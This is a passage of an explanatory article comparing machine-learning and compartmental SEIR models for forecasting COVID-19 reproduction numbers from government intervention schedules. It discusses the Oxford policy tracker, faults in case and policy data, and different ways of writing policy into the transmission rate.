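# Forecasting COVID-19 reproduction numbers from government policy: machine learning compared with compartmental epidemic models

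## What does it mean to predict a reproduction number from a policy schedule?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments tried to slow infection by closing schools and workplaces, limiting gatherings, restricting travel and telling people to stay at home. Epidemiologists call such measures non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) because they don't involve drugs or vaccines. NPIs were costly, but governments had few other ways to slow infection until the first vaccines arrived at the end of 2020. A government that wanted to reopen schools in May needed some idea of how that would affect infections in June.

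Epidemiologists had models for questions of this kind long before 2020. During the pandemic, researchers also tried machine learning, training computer programs on records of what many governments had done and how their case counts changed afterwards. The best-documented example is *From Prediction to Prescription* (Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues, May 2020), by a team at the University of Texas at Austin and the technology company Cognizant. The team trained a neural network (a program that adjusts many internal numbers until its outputs match known examples) to predict how fast cases would grow under a given set of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs).

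### What a reproduction number measures

The basic reproduction number, R_0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. Common estimates for the original strain of SARS-CoV-2 are near 3. During an epidemic, some people are immune and most have changed their habits, so forecasters use the time-varying reproduction number, R_t. This is the average number of people one infected person infects at time t, given the current immunity, behaviour and restrictions. If R_0 is 3, immunity and interventions together have to prevent two of every three infections to bring R_t down to 1.

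An epidemic grows when R_t is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Suppose 100 people in a town catch the virus and R_t is 1.2. They infect 120 others, those 120 infect 144, and the sixth round of transmission reaches about 299 people. If R_t is 0.8 instead, the first 100 infect 80, those 80 infect 64, and the sixth round reaches only about 26. At exactly 1, each round is the same size as the last. Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues (2026), in *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number*, call this value the control threshold, and note that estimating how close an epidemic is to it can help a government decide whether to tighten or loosen its interventions.

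R_t measures growth per round of transmission, but not how long a round takes. For that, epidemiologists need the generation interval, the time from one infection to the next infection it causes. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023) pooled published estimates in *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time of SARS-CoV-2* and found a mean of about five days for the original virus and about three for Omicron BA.1, a variant that spread from late 2021. The six rounds in the example take a month if each lasts five days. If each lasts three days, ten rounds fit in a month, and at the same R_t of 1.2 the tenth reaches about 619 people, more than twice as many as the sixth.

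A model that predicts R_t is predicting an estimate of R_t, because nobody can observe R_t directly. Analysts estimate it from reported cases by assuming a generation interval and allowing for the delay between infection and reporting, and both steps can introduce error. In *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020) tested common methods on simulated epidemics, where the true value was known. Assuming too long a generation interval moved the estimates away from 1, making them too high in a growing epidemic and too low in a shrinking one. Milando and colleagues describe a comparison of eight estimation approaches on German COVID-19 data, in which the estimates could differ substantially, largely because teams assumed different generation intervals and smoothed over different numbers of days.

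Epidemiologists define R_t in two ways, which respond to policy at different times. The instantaneous version compares today's infections with the number and infectiousness of the people who could be causing them. The case version counts everyone whom the people infected today will eventually infect. If a lockdown begins tomorrow, the instantaneous number falls tomorrow, when contacts fall, but the case number is already lower today because people infected today will spend their infectious days under lockdown. Gostic and colleagues recommend the instantaneous version for studying how a policy change affected transmission on a particular date, and it is the usual meaning of R_t in work on NPIs.

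### The forecasting task

A policy schedule lists which NPIs are in force, and how strictly, on each day of a period. It can be a record of the past or a plan for the future. To make a forecast, the modeller gives the model a region's past infections, its past policy, and a schedule for the weeks or months ahead. The model has to predict how strongly the virus will spread on each future day, and from that the number of new cases.

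Predicting transmission first, rather than predicting cases directly, makes countries easier to compare. A large country with 10,000 new cases a day and a small one with 50 have very different case counts, but their epidemics may be growing at the same rate under similar restrictions. Miikkulainen and colleagues chose a growth factor as their target for this reason. It puts countries, and different phases of one country's epidemic, on a common scale, so a program can learn from all of them at once.

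The task became a public competition in late 2020, the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, which grew out of the work by Miikkulainen's team. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Computer Models Select the Best Public Health Interventions for COVID-19?*, entrants had to submit models that predicted daily new cases in more than 200 regions, and the organisers then compared the predictions with what happened over three weeks. Zehtabian, Khodadadeh and colleagues (2021), who entered the competition, describe the data in *Predicting infections in the Covid-19 pandemic* as two daily streams, a context stream of infections and deaths and an action stream of NPIs. Only the action stream is available for future days, because governments can announce their plans in advance, so the model has to predict future infections itself.

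R_t also depends heavily on factors the schedule leaves out, including new variants, vaccination, weariness with restrictions and differences in compliance. Two regions can therefore have quite different epidemics under the same schedule, as can one region in two different months.

### Two ways to build the model

A mechanistic model starts from an assumption about how infection spreads. In the most common kind, the compartmental model, people move between states such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, at rates that the modeller sets or estimates from data. The model has few parameters, and each describes something real, such as how long people stay infectious or how readily they infect others. Modellers usually represent policy by assuming that each NPI lowers transmission by some amount. Because the assumption about how infection spreads should hold whatever the government does,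 a modeller can change the policy and still have a reason to trust the result. But the modeller has to find the right parameter values, and in the spring of 2020 much about transmission, prevalence and immunity was unknown. Miikkulainen and colleagues also objected that the effect of an NPI varies with culture, economy and the stage of the epidemic, and that NPIs interact in ways that a fixed reduction for each one cannot represent.

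A data-driven model makes few such assumptions or none. It contains a flexible function with a very large number of parameters, most of which have no meaning a person could name, and training adjusts them until the function reproduces what happened in many places. If closing schools has less effect when workplaces are already shut, the model can in principle learn that from the histories of those places without anyone having described it. Miikkulainen's team called such models phenomenological, meaning that they can predict an outcome without explaining how it comes about.

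The standard objection to the second approach is the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. It holds that past associations alone are a poor guide to the effect of an intervention, because the intervention may change the conditions that produced those associations. *Informing policy via dynamic models*, a study of cholera in Haiti, applies this argument to epidemics and concludes that a model meant to predict the effect of an intervention needs a causal interpretation as well as a good fit to the data. Lau, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* that because behaviour, immunity and policy keep affecting one another, a model that did well on past data can make confident but wrong predictions about a later period.

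*Neural Network Augmented Compartmental Pandemic Models* (2022) describes an effort to predict Austria's estimated reproduction number from its NPI record and the weather. The researchers first tried linear regression, which adds up a fixed contribution from each input. It accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the data. But when they set several NPIs to zero to represent lifting restrictions, the regression could return negative reproduction numbers, which are impossible because the number is an average count of the people each infected person infects. A neural network did not show this fault. This suggests that a close fit to a country's past policies is weak evidence that a model will predict well under policies the country hasn't tried.

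Mechanistic models have their own trouble with data. *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model* sets out the trade-off in terms borrowed from the epidemiologists Holmdahl and Buckee. Models that fit a curve to early data tend to hold only while circumstances stay as they were, so one fitted during a lockdown should fail after it ends. Mechanistic models can cope with the change, but it is hard to recover their relatively many parameters from case data. (They are few only by comparison with a neural network's.)

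In practice, the two approaches overlap. Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes*, modeled mechanistically how infections produce further infections, but used a regression on government interventions or people's mobility to determine R_t. They fitted the model jointly across regions so that estimates for places with little data could draw on data from the rest, an approach that grew out of an analysis of 11 European countries. Miikkulainen's network, in turn, includes a correction for people who have already been cases, which comes from epidemic theory and was not learned by the network.

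### Why learning from data looked possible in spring 2020

Machine learning needs many examples, and an epidemic in one country supplies only one. Records of earlier outbreaks were sparse, but during COVID-19 health authorities across the world published case counts every day. Policy records took longer to appear because newspapers reported each closure and ban, but at first nobody gathered the reports into a common format. In the United States such datasets began to appear only in April 2020, and by then a group at Oxford University was compiling a daily record for most countries.

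The timing of the epidemic helped too. The virus reached China and other parts of Asia before the rest of the world, so a country at the start of its first wave could look at others that were weeks ahead. Miikkulainen and colleagues saw this lag as a chance to "front-run" the epidemic by training a program on the places hit first and using it to predict what was coming in the places hit later. Governments had also reacted differently. Some closed nearly everything, others much less, and they acted at different stages of their outbreaks. These differences were in effect a large and badly controlled experiment, and without them a program could not have told the effect of a policy from the ordinary course of an epidemic.

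By the middle of May, only a few months of data were available, and most countries had little experience of lifting restrictions, the decision they now faced. Miikkulainen's team presented its system as a proof of concept and wrote that the data were not yet good enough for reliable advice on, for example, whether a particular country could safely drop a given measure on a given date. The team expected such advice to become possible within months, as the data improved.

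### Forecasts and what-if projections

An unconditional forecast is a statement about what will happen, such as "cases will fall by half in June". A conditional forecast, also called a scenario projection, is a statement about what would happen if a given condition held, such as "cases will fall by half in June if schools stay closed". Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* that both rest on assumptions about policy and behaviour. A forecaster has to account for uncertainty about future policy in the prediction, whereas someone making a projection fixes the policy and usually does not estimate how likely it is.

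If a model projects 1,000 daily cases with schools closed and 3,000 with schools open, and there is a 75 percent chance that schools stay closed, the unconditional forecast is the weighted average, 1,500. A hospital can sensibly use that number to plan its staffing, even though the model projects it under neither policy. It is useless to a minister deciding about schools, because it already includes a guess about that decision. Runge and colleagues note that scenarios can be combined in this way into a proper forecast if they cover the important uncertainties and someone assigns each a likelihood.

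A model that takes a policy schedule as input produces forecasts that are conditional on that schedule. In one demonstration, Miikkulainen's team started from 18 April 2020 and projected 180 days ahead for four countries, once with the current NPIs held fixed and once with none. Projected cases eventually fell to zero with the NPIs in place, while without them cases rose steeply and then declined as the population became immune. The team compared the first 14 days with real case counts and found a good match. Later comparisons are harder because a country that changes its measures in June has followed neither schedule, so its case count in September cannot show whether either curve was right. A fair test would use the policies the government adopted as input, but forecasts for the policies it rejected would remain untested.

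People mixed up the two kinds of claim from early on. In March 2020 Imperial College London published projections of very large death tolls in Britain and the United States in the absence of social distancing. Both governments then acted, and the epidemic departed from the projected path. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* cites this as a typical case, in which projections stopped matching reality because their condition no longer held. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. In a talk summarised in the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College said that people often call several different products "forecasts". In his usage, a projection assumes that current conditions continue and a scenario assumes some particular change in them, while Runge and colleagues use "scenario projection" for any conditional prediction.

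### A warning about the letter R

Several machine-learning papers use the letter R for something other than a reproduction number. Miikkulainen and colleagues define R_n as today's smoothed new cases divided by yesterday's, with a correction for people already recorded as cases. *Predicting COVID-19 pandemic waves including vaccination data with deep learning* (Begga, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues, 2023) also uses R for a ratio between consecutive days, rescaled by the share of people still susceptible. The Austrian network, by contrast, predicts an estimated reproduction number.

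The daily case ratio is attractive because, as *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* explains, an analyst can calculate growth from case counts alone, while R_t requires an assumed generation interval. Both quantities have a dividing line at or near 1, which makes them easy to confuse, but their sizes are not comparable. If every round of transmission takes five days, an R_t of 1.2 means cases grow by a little under 4 percent a day, a daily ratio of about 1.04. A daily ratio of 1.2 would mean an R_t of about 2.5, with cases doubling in less than four days.

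The same numerical error also has a larger effect in the daily ratio than in R_t. If daily cases are actually flat, a model that estimates R_t at 1.05 will predict that they grow by about a third over a month, while one that estimates the daily ratio at 1.05 will predict that they more than quadruple.

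## What data do the models learn from, and what do the data hide?

Miikkulainen's team and the XPRIZE entrants took their NPI data from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker (OxCGRT) and calculated growth from the cases health authorities reported. Both sources have faults, and a model often cannot separate these faults from the effects of policy.

### The Oxford policy record

Researchers at the Blavatnik School of Government started the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker in March 2020. The final dataset has 25 indicators for 185 countries and 210 states, provinces and cities, and covers every day from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2022. More than 1,500 volunteers searched government websites and news reports, translated each rule into a number and archived the source. Hale, Angrist and colleagues explain in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19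 Government Response Tracker)* that they preferred daily values to a list of policies with start and end dates because daily values are easier to match to case counts.

Indicators C1 to C8 cover closures and limits on movement. The H series covers health measures, including public information campaigns (H1), testing (H2), contact tracing (H3) and face coverings (H6). Other indicators cover economic support and vaccination.

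Most indicators are ordinal, meaning their levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2022) defines four levels for school closing (C1). Level 0 means no measures. Level 1 means the government recommends closing schools, or all schools are open but operate very differently from normal. At level 2, the government requires some schools to close, for example only high schools or only public schools. At level 3, it requires schools to close at all stages of education. The other closure indicators follow the same pattern.

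| Indicator | Levels | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|
| C1 School closing | 0–3 | All levels of education closed |
| C2 Workplace closing | 0–3 | All but essential workplaces closed |
| C3 Public events | 0–2 | Cancellation required |
| C4 Gatherings | 0–4 | Limit of 10 people or fewer |
| C5 Public transport | 0–2 | Closed, or off limits to most people |
| C6 Staying at home | 0–3 | Minimal exceptions, such as one trip a week |
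| C7 Internal movement | 0–2 | Restrictions in force |
| C8 International travel | 0–4 | Ban on all arrivals or closed border |

Each of C1 to C7 also has a flag, which is 1 if the rule applies nationwide and 0 if it applies only in part of the country.

To describe a government's restrictions with one number, the Oxford team calculates a stringency index from C1 to C8 and H1. Each indicator first becomes a score between 0 and 100:

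score = 100 × (level − 0.5 if the rule is regional) / highest possible level

An indicator at level 0 scores 0, and the index is the simple average of the nine indicator scores. The final edition of *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Closing some schools nationwide (level 2 of 3) scores 66.67. A regional ban on public events (level 2 of 2) scores 75, while a national ban would score 100. The nine scores in the example add up to 395.84, so the index is 43.98.

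This formula gives a step from level 1 to level 2 the same weight as a step from 2 to 3, although nobody knows whether the two steps have the same effect on infection. It also scores a missing indicator as 0, so gaps in a country's record make its policy look less strict than it was. Hale and colleagues advise researchers who study the effects of policy to select and weight the indicators for themselves.

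Machine-learning teams generally gave their models the level of each policy separately and let training determine the weights. Miikkulainen and colleagues used the eight closure indicators, without the regional flags. The XPRIZE organisers used twelve, adding H1, H2, H3 and H6. *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024) describes these twelve as the policies over which governments have immediate daily control.

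The record kept changing while in use. Until November 2020, level 1 of the school indicator meant only that a government recommended closing. The Oxford team then widened it to include schools that were open with major changes, and edited earlier entries to match. A network trained in May 2020 and one trained in 2021 could therefore have learned from different values for the same school policy on the same day. The team also published entries as soon as volunteers submitted them and checked them later. By the end of the project, a second person had reviewed 66 percent of the more than 8 million data points, and Hale and colleagues report that the review process changed 18 percent. Testing an old forecasting method on the final dataset therefore gives it cleaner inputs than forecasters had at the time.

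### How far trackers disagree

More than 40 groups compiled policy records during the pandemic. One of the largest datasets is CoronaNet, which lists individual policies, whereas OxCGRT gives a value for each day. Hale and colleagues compared the two projects' summary indices. Within a country, the indices rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), but across countries the correlation was only 0.275.

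Much of this gap arises because the CoronaNet index measures a government's willingness to act relative to what other governments are doing. Nigeria and the United States both closed primary schools in March 2020, but the United States did so earlier and scored a standard deviation higher. The two indices would give similar information to a model that learns from changes within each country, but not to one that compares countries. The comparison does not show how often the two projects disagree about a single fact, such as whether a country's schools were closed on a given day.

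Some researchers built their own indicators because the standard trackers lacked the local detail they needed. *COVID-19 data are messy* warns that such teams may define similar measures differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

### From case counts to a daily ratio

The NPI-LSTM, as the network of Miikkulainen and colleagues is called, learns to predict a number that the team calculates from reported cases in three steps. If x_n is the number of new cases on day n, the first step is to average the past week:

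z_n = (x_n + x_(n−1) + … + x_(n−6)) / 7

The second step is to divide this average by the previous day's, z_n / z_(n−1). The third is to correct for people who have already been cases and whom the team assumes to be immune. If P is the population and y_(n−1) is the total number of cases recorded by the day before, the daily case ratio is

R_n = (z_n / z_(n−1)) × P / (P − y_(n−1))

Suppose a country of 10 million people has recorded 100,000 cases, and its weekly average of new cases rises from 1,000 to 1,050 a day. The uncorrected ratio is 1.05. The correction multiplies this by 10 million / 9.9 million, or about 1.01, giving an R_n of about 1.06.

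Seven-day averages for consecutive days share six days of data, so the difference between them depends only on today's count and the count a week earlier. In the example, today's count must be 350 higher than that earlier count to raise the average by 50.

*Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*, by Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues, whose team was one of the two XPRIZE winners, uses the same target and connects it to the simplest compartmental model. In that model, each infectious person infects β others a day when everyone is susceptible, and a fraction μ of infectious people recover or die each day. If S people in a population of P are still susceptible, the number of infectious people changes each day by a factor of 1 − μ + β × S/P. Multiplying this factor by P/S to correct for immunity gives β + (1 − μ) × P/S.

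The correction is meant to remove the effect of immunity, but this result shows that its second term grows as S shrinks. With β at 0.3 and μ at 0.2, the corrected ratio rises from 1.10 at the start of the epidemic to 1.19 once a tenth of the population is immune, even if nobody has changed their behaviour. This happens because the correction scales up both new infections and the number of yesterday's infectious people who are still infectious today, while immunity reduces only new infections.

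Using recorded cases for y causes an error in the opposite direction. If a country detects only one infection in four, a million recorded cases mean that four million people have some immunity, but the correction accounts for only one million of them. Neither error was large in most countries in spring 2020, when recorded cases were a tiny share of the population, but both can grow in a forecast that runs until much of the population has caught the virus.

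### R_t from the same case counts

Epidemiologists can estimate the instantaneous R_t with the renewal equation:

I_t = R_t × (w_1 × I_(t−1) + w_2 × I_(t−2) + …)

where I_t is the number of new infections on day t and w_s is the probability that a generation interval lasts s days. Suppose a quarter of intervals last four days, half last five and a quarter last six. If there were 120 infections four days ago, 110 five days ago and 100 six days ago, the weighted sum is 110. If there are 132 today, R_t is 132/110, or 1.2.

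*A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers during Epidemics* (Cori, Ferguson and colleagues, 2013) turned this equation into a widely used method. It assumes that R_t stays constant over a short window, often a week, and calculates a range of plausible values that narrows as case numbers rise. A daily case ratio has no such range. A rise from 10 cases to 12 and a rise from 10,000 to 12,000 both give 1.2, and the NPI-LSTM's training treats them as equally reliable.

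If growth is steady, the ratio can be converted into R_t. With a generation interval of exactly five days, daily infections are multiplied by the daily ratio five times between one generation of infections and the next. An uncorrected ratio of 1.05 therefore corresponds to an R_t of 1.05^5, or about 1.28.

Real generation intervals vary from person to person. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2007) shows that R_t is then 1 divided by the average of q^(−s) over all the intervals s, where q is the daily ratio. For a given mean interval and growth rate, R_t is always highest when the intervals are identical. The table shows the effect of spread when the mean is five days. Its last two columns assume a gamma distribution, a common choice for such delays.

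| Daily ratio | All intervals 5 days | Standard deviation 2 days | Standard deviation 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| 1.20 | 2.49 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

In a growing epidemic, recently infected people outnumber those infected earlier, so short intervals produce a disproportionate share of new infections and a lower R_t can sustain the same growth. This effect is small when growth is slow. The mean interval matters more. With a mean of three days, roughly the figure for Omicron BA.1, a daily growth ratio of 1.05 corresponds to an R_t of only 1.16.

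The conversion fails for a while after a sudden change in transmission, such as a lockdown, because today's infections reflect the new R_t, but the people causing them caught the virus under the old one.

### Faults in the case counts

Underreporting biases the uncorrected ratio only when the detection rate changes. If a country detects one infection in five every day, the missing infections cancel out when one day's average is divided by another's. But suppose infections are flat while expanded testing raises the detection rate from 20 to 30 percent over two weeks. Reported cases rise by half, and the daily ratio is about 1.03 throughout, equivalent to an R_t of about 1.16. If the government closed workplaces shortly before, a model can learn that the closures did little or even increased transmission.

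The testing indicator, H2, offers only partial protection because it describes who may get a test, not how many people do. Janko, Reščič and colleagues (2023), some of whom belonged to the other winning XPRIZE team, also collected actual testing rates for *Optimizing non-pharmaceutical intervention strategies against COVID-19 using artificial intelligence*. They left these rates out of their final model after finding that a more elaborate selection of inputs brought no significant improvement. Before evaluating the model's predictions, they also dropped 41 of their 235 territories because their epidemiological model could not fit the data accurately, for example where reported infections were too low. Their accuracy figures therefore apply only to places with usable records.

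Many laboratories and health offices report fewer cases on weekends, a pattern Miikkulainen and colleagues noticed in France and Spain. A seven-day average removes this pattern if it repeats every week, but public holidays and backlogs disrupt it. Suppose a country with a steady 1,000 cases a day adds 1,400 old cases to a single day's count. The weekly average jumps to 1,200, a ratio of 1.2. It stays there for six days, then falls back to 1,000 when that day drops out of the window, a ratio of 0.83. Neither change reflects a change in infections, but if a new restriction takes effect between them, the model can wrongly learn to predict a drop after such restrictions. Miikkulainen's team capped training ratios at 2, which limits the largest jumps but leaves one of 1.2 unchanged.

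Every data point lags behind infection by about 17 days, because the team put the time from infection to detection at roughly two weeks and averaging over the past week adds about three days. If a government closes workplaces on 1 March, cases will mostly reflect earlier behaviour until about 18 March. A model given only the current day's policy would associate the strictest rules with the rapid growth that had prompted them. The NPI-LSTM receives 21 days of policy, only a few days more than the average delay.

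The delay also varies between people, since some get tested soon after they fall ill and others much later. A sharp drop in infections therefore shows up as a gradual decline in cases, so a model can wrongly learn that an NPI works slowly when it worked at once. Researchers who estimate R_t have the same problem. Gostic and colleagues recommend reconstructing the dates of infection first, but caution that subtracting a randomly drawn delay from each report date, which is one simple way to do this, blurs sudden changes even further.

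### Faults in the policy record

China, Italy and the United States imposed many of their restrictions region by region, which a single national value cannot represent. When a regional rule is stricter than the national one, the Oxford volunteers record the regional rule. If one city closes all its schools, the whole country is recorded at level 3 for school closing, with a flag to show that the rule is regional. A model without the flags receives the same input as if every school in the country had closed. National case counts barely change, so the model learns that closing schools has little effect. Hale and colleagues recommend using regional data, where available, for large and varied countries. The final dataset includes regional data for Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States.

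Even a uniform national rule loses detail when a volunteer records it as a level. Britain and France both had level 2 stay-at-home orders in spring 2020, but only the French had to fill in a form before going out. Level 3 of the travel indicator can mean a ban on arrivals from one region or from most of the world.

The levels also don't show whether people obeyed, because the tracker doesn't measure enforcement or compliance. Hale and colleagues call this a critical limitation. If people tire of a lockdown and start visiting friends again, infections rise while every indicator stays the same. The NPI-LSTM can then attribute the rise only to the recent course of the epidemic, its only other input. Infections can also fall while the indicators stay the same, if people act before a policy takes effect. The volunteers date a policy from the day it takes effect, so if a government announces a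 lockdown on Friday and imposes it on Monday, the data still show the old policy over the weekend, even if people are already staying home.

Policy levels can also depend on the number of cases. Volunteers sometimes lowered a country's recorded contact-tracing level when daily cases were high and credible reports suggested that tracers had missed people's contacts. This made the record more realistic, but a model may learn that low tracing levels cause surges when sometimes the surge led to the low level. Governments also responded to cases in different ways. During 2020 and early 2021, many countries trying to eliminate the virus issued stay-at-home orders at lower and lower case levels, while Hale and colleagues found that countries trying only to limit its spread tended to wait longer with each wave. The same order therefore came at different points in an outbreak, depending on the country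 and the year.

Governments tended to introduce NPIs together. Most countries moved to a high level of response within the same two weeks of March 2020, often before their tenth COVID-19 death. When schools, workplaces and public events all close in one week, case counts can show the combined effect but not how much each closure contributed. This is also a central problem in estimating causal effects. A network can divide the effect among the closures in many ways that fit past data equally well but give different forecasts when a government reopens only the schools.

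Even years of data leave most combinations of policies unobserved. Lozano and colleagues counted 7,776,000 possible combinations of levels for the twelve XPRIZE indicators. Three years of daily records from 235 regions contain about 258,000 region-days, which would cover only about 3 percent of the combinations even if each had a different one. The later data are more varied, though. By the end of 2020, about 80 percent of countries had relaxed their workplace restrictions at some point, and about 40 percent had tightened them again. The first NPI-LSTM was trained on data up to early May, which included very little of this relaxing and tightening.

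The extreme case is an NPI that almost never changes, such as public information campaigns (H1), which nearly every government ran nearly all the time. As a result, Janko and colleagues found that their linear regression used H1 as a baseline to add to every prediction, which gave it an implausibly large effect. They had to set its effect by hand, using another team's estimates of how information campaigns compared with four other NPIs.

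## How do compartmental models represent policy?

In most compartmental models of COVID-19, closing schools or banning gatherings changes a single number, the transmission rate. The rest of the model describes the course of an infection and mostly stays the same whatever the government does. Modellers therefore had to decide how the transmission rate should respond to policy, and their choices differed widely.

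### The SEIR equations

The usual starting point is the SEIR model, which sorts a population of N people into four compartments. Susceptible people (S) can catch the virus. Exposed people (E) have caught it but can't yet pass it on, while infectious people (I) can. Recovered people (R) can no longer infect anyone or catch the virus again, and this compartment often includes the dead. (This R counts people and is not a reproduction number.) Four equations give the daily change in each compartment:

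dS/dt = −β × S × I / N

dE/dt = β × S × I / N − σ × E

dI/dt = σ × E − γ × I

dR/dt = γ × I

An infectious person would infect β others a day if everyone were susceptible. This transmission rate depends on how many contacts people have and how likely each contact is to pass on the virus. Only a fraction S/N of those contacts are with susceptible people, so I infectious people cause β × S × I / N new infections a day. The other two rates are the inverses of durations. If people spend three days exposed on average, a third of them become infectious each day, so σ is 1/3. If they stay infectious for five days, the recovery rate γ is 1/5.

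The reproduction number follows directly. An infectious person infects β × S/N others a day for an average of 1/γ days, so

R_t = β × S / (γ × N)

With an infectious period of five days and an R_0 of 2.5, β is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 a day. Early in the epidemic, when nearly everyone is susceptible, a government must cut β by 68 percent, to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 a day, to bring R_t down to 0.8. With a latent period of three days, infections grow by about 16 percent a day before the cut and shrink by 2.6 percent a day once the decline is steady. At those rates, it takes about 11 weeks to undo two weeks of growth.

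Immunity also lowers R_t, by reducing S, but it had little to do with the end of Europe's first wave. Linka, Peirlinck and Kuhl (2020), in *The reproduction number of COVID-19 and its correlation with public health interventions*, fitted an SEIR model to case counts from the 27 countries of the European Union. They estimated that the reproduction number fell from an average of 4.22 at the start to 0.67 by 10 May 2020. Luxembourg had the highest share of recorded cases, 0.72 percent of its population. Even if the true number of infections there was ten times as high, immunity would have lowered R_t by only about 7 percent. Nearly all of the fall must have come from a lower β, although the equations can't separate the effect of government orders from that of people's own caution.

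### Writing policy into the transmission rate

The simplest way to represent a lockdown is as a step change in β. The modeller sets β to 0.5 until the day the order takes effect and to 0.16 from then on. The dates can come from the policy record or from the case data. *Projecting and comparing non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in major economies* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier model in which Dehning and colleagues took the dates from case data, using a statistical method to find the days on which transmission changed abruptly.

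When several measures are in force, the modeller also needs a rule for combining their effects, and a common one is to multiply the shares of transmission that remain. If R_0 is 3.0, closing schools removes 20 percent of transmission and closing workplaces removes 30 percent of what remains, then R_t early in the epidemic is 3.0 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.68. The reductions can come from expert judgement. *Impact of public health interventions to curb SARS-CoV-2 spread* used an expert panel for a German SEIR model and defined the effect of each measure as its efficacy times the share of people who comply. The panel gave testing and isolation an efficacy of 49 percent and a compliance of 78 percent, for an effect of about 38 percent. The effect was about 31 percent for keeping distance and about 26 percent for masks. Under the multiplication rule, the three measures together would lower an R_0 of 3.0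 to 0.94.

Another rule is to add. Wilk, Łakomiec and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of government policies on the COVID-19 pandemic unraveled by mathematical modelling*, used 13 measures from the Oxford tracker and the formula

β(t) = b × (1 − a_1 × o_1(t) − a_2 × o_2(t) − … − a_13 × o_13(t))

Here b is a country's transmission rate without restrictions, o_i(t) is the strictness of measure i on a scale from 0 to 1, and a_i is the share of transmission that the measure removes at full strength. With the German panel's three figures, this additive formula would lower an R_0 of 3.0 to 0.14 instead of 0.94. An effect estimated under one rule therefore can't be used under the other. The additive formula also gives a negative β if the shares total more than 1, much as linear regression produced negative reproduction numbers for Austria.

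Wilk and colleagues had to estimate the shares from case counts, and one country's history was not enough. In Poland, for example, debt relief and contact tracing began too close together for a model to separate their effects. Fitting each of 42 European countries separately requires 588 parameters, and models fitted that way matched past cases closely but predicted poorly. The team got better results with 55 parameters, using the same 13 effects for every country and a separate b for each.

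Other modellers leave out individual measures and describe a country's whole response with a smooth curve. The best-known example is DELPHI, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that adds compartments for people who are undetected, quarantined, in hospital or dead. Bertsimas, Boussioux and colleagues (2020), in *From predictions to prescriptions*, presented it as part of a larger set of tools for hospitals and governments, and Li, Tazi Bouardi and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting COVID-19 and Analyzing the Effect of Government Interventions*, later published it separately. DELPHI multiplies a baseline infection rate by

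1 + (2/π) × arctan(−(t − t_0)/ω)

This factor starts near 2, passes through 1 on day t_0 and then falls towards 0. The parameter ω sets how quickly it falls. If ω is 10, the factor is 1.5 ten days before t_0 and 0.5 ten days after it. The shape is meant to capture a slow early reaction, a sharp drop as measures take effect, and diminishing returns after that.

The DELPHI team fitted t_0 and ω to each area's cases and deaths, without using policy data. It then compared the fitted curves from 167 areas with the policies in force to project the effect of a policy change. Under stay-at-home orders, the infection rate averaged about 26 percent of the rate without restrictions, enough to bring an R_0 of 3 down to about 0.8. The team could then raise an area's curve by the difference between the average rates under its current policy and a looser one. But the fitted curve can only fall, and governments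 usually issued stay-at-home orders after other measures, so the low average may partly reflect how late the orders came.

He et al. used an even simpler curve, β(t) = a_0 × e^(−λt), and called λ the policy intensity factor. At a λ of 0.03, β halves about every 23 days. They fitted λ to case data from the 15 largest economies. It was above 0.05 in countries with strong NPIs, such as China and Italy, and 0.03 or less in countries with light ones, such as the United States and Britain. Because λ is estimated from case data, it measures how fast transmission fell, whether or not policy was the cause.

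Linka and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve that levels off at a value fitted to the data instead of at zero. This choice has little effect at first but a large effect later. The table shows R_t under the three curves, ignoring immunity, with parameters chosen so that all three fall from about 2.4 or 2.5 to about 1 in the first month.

| Curve | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
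| Exponential (He and colleagues) | 2.50 | 1.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Arctan (DELPHI) | 2.39 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| S-curve with a floor of 0.8 (Linka and colleagues) | 2.42 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

These curves are hard to tell apart using a month of noisy case counts, but under the first two the epidemic soon nearly disappears. He and colleagues projected that it would last 308 days in the United States and 309 in Britain, ending before 2021, but both countries had severe waves that winter. The DELPHI team had to change its curve too. The version in *Where to locate COVID-19 mass vaccination facilities?* (2021) adds a bell-shaped term that temporarily raises transmission during a resurgence. Modellers can fit this term only after cases have started to rise again.

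A few models represent policy without changing β. Linka and colleagues describe studies that kept the reproduction number constant and shrank the population instead, as if a lockdown had put most people out of the virus's reach. Across 30 Chinese provinces, the fitted population averaged about one in 19,000 residents. This method can reproduce a finished outbreak, but the population size is chosen only to fit the curve, and the model doesn't determine how it should change when a government lifts restrictions.

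### Recovering the transmission rate from data

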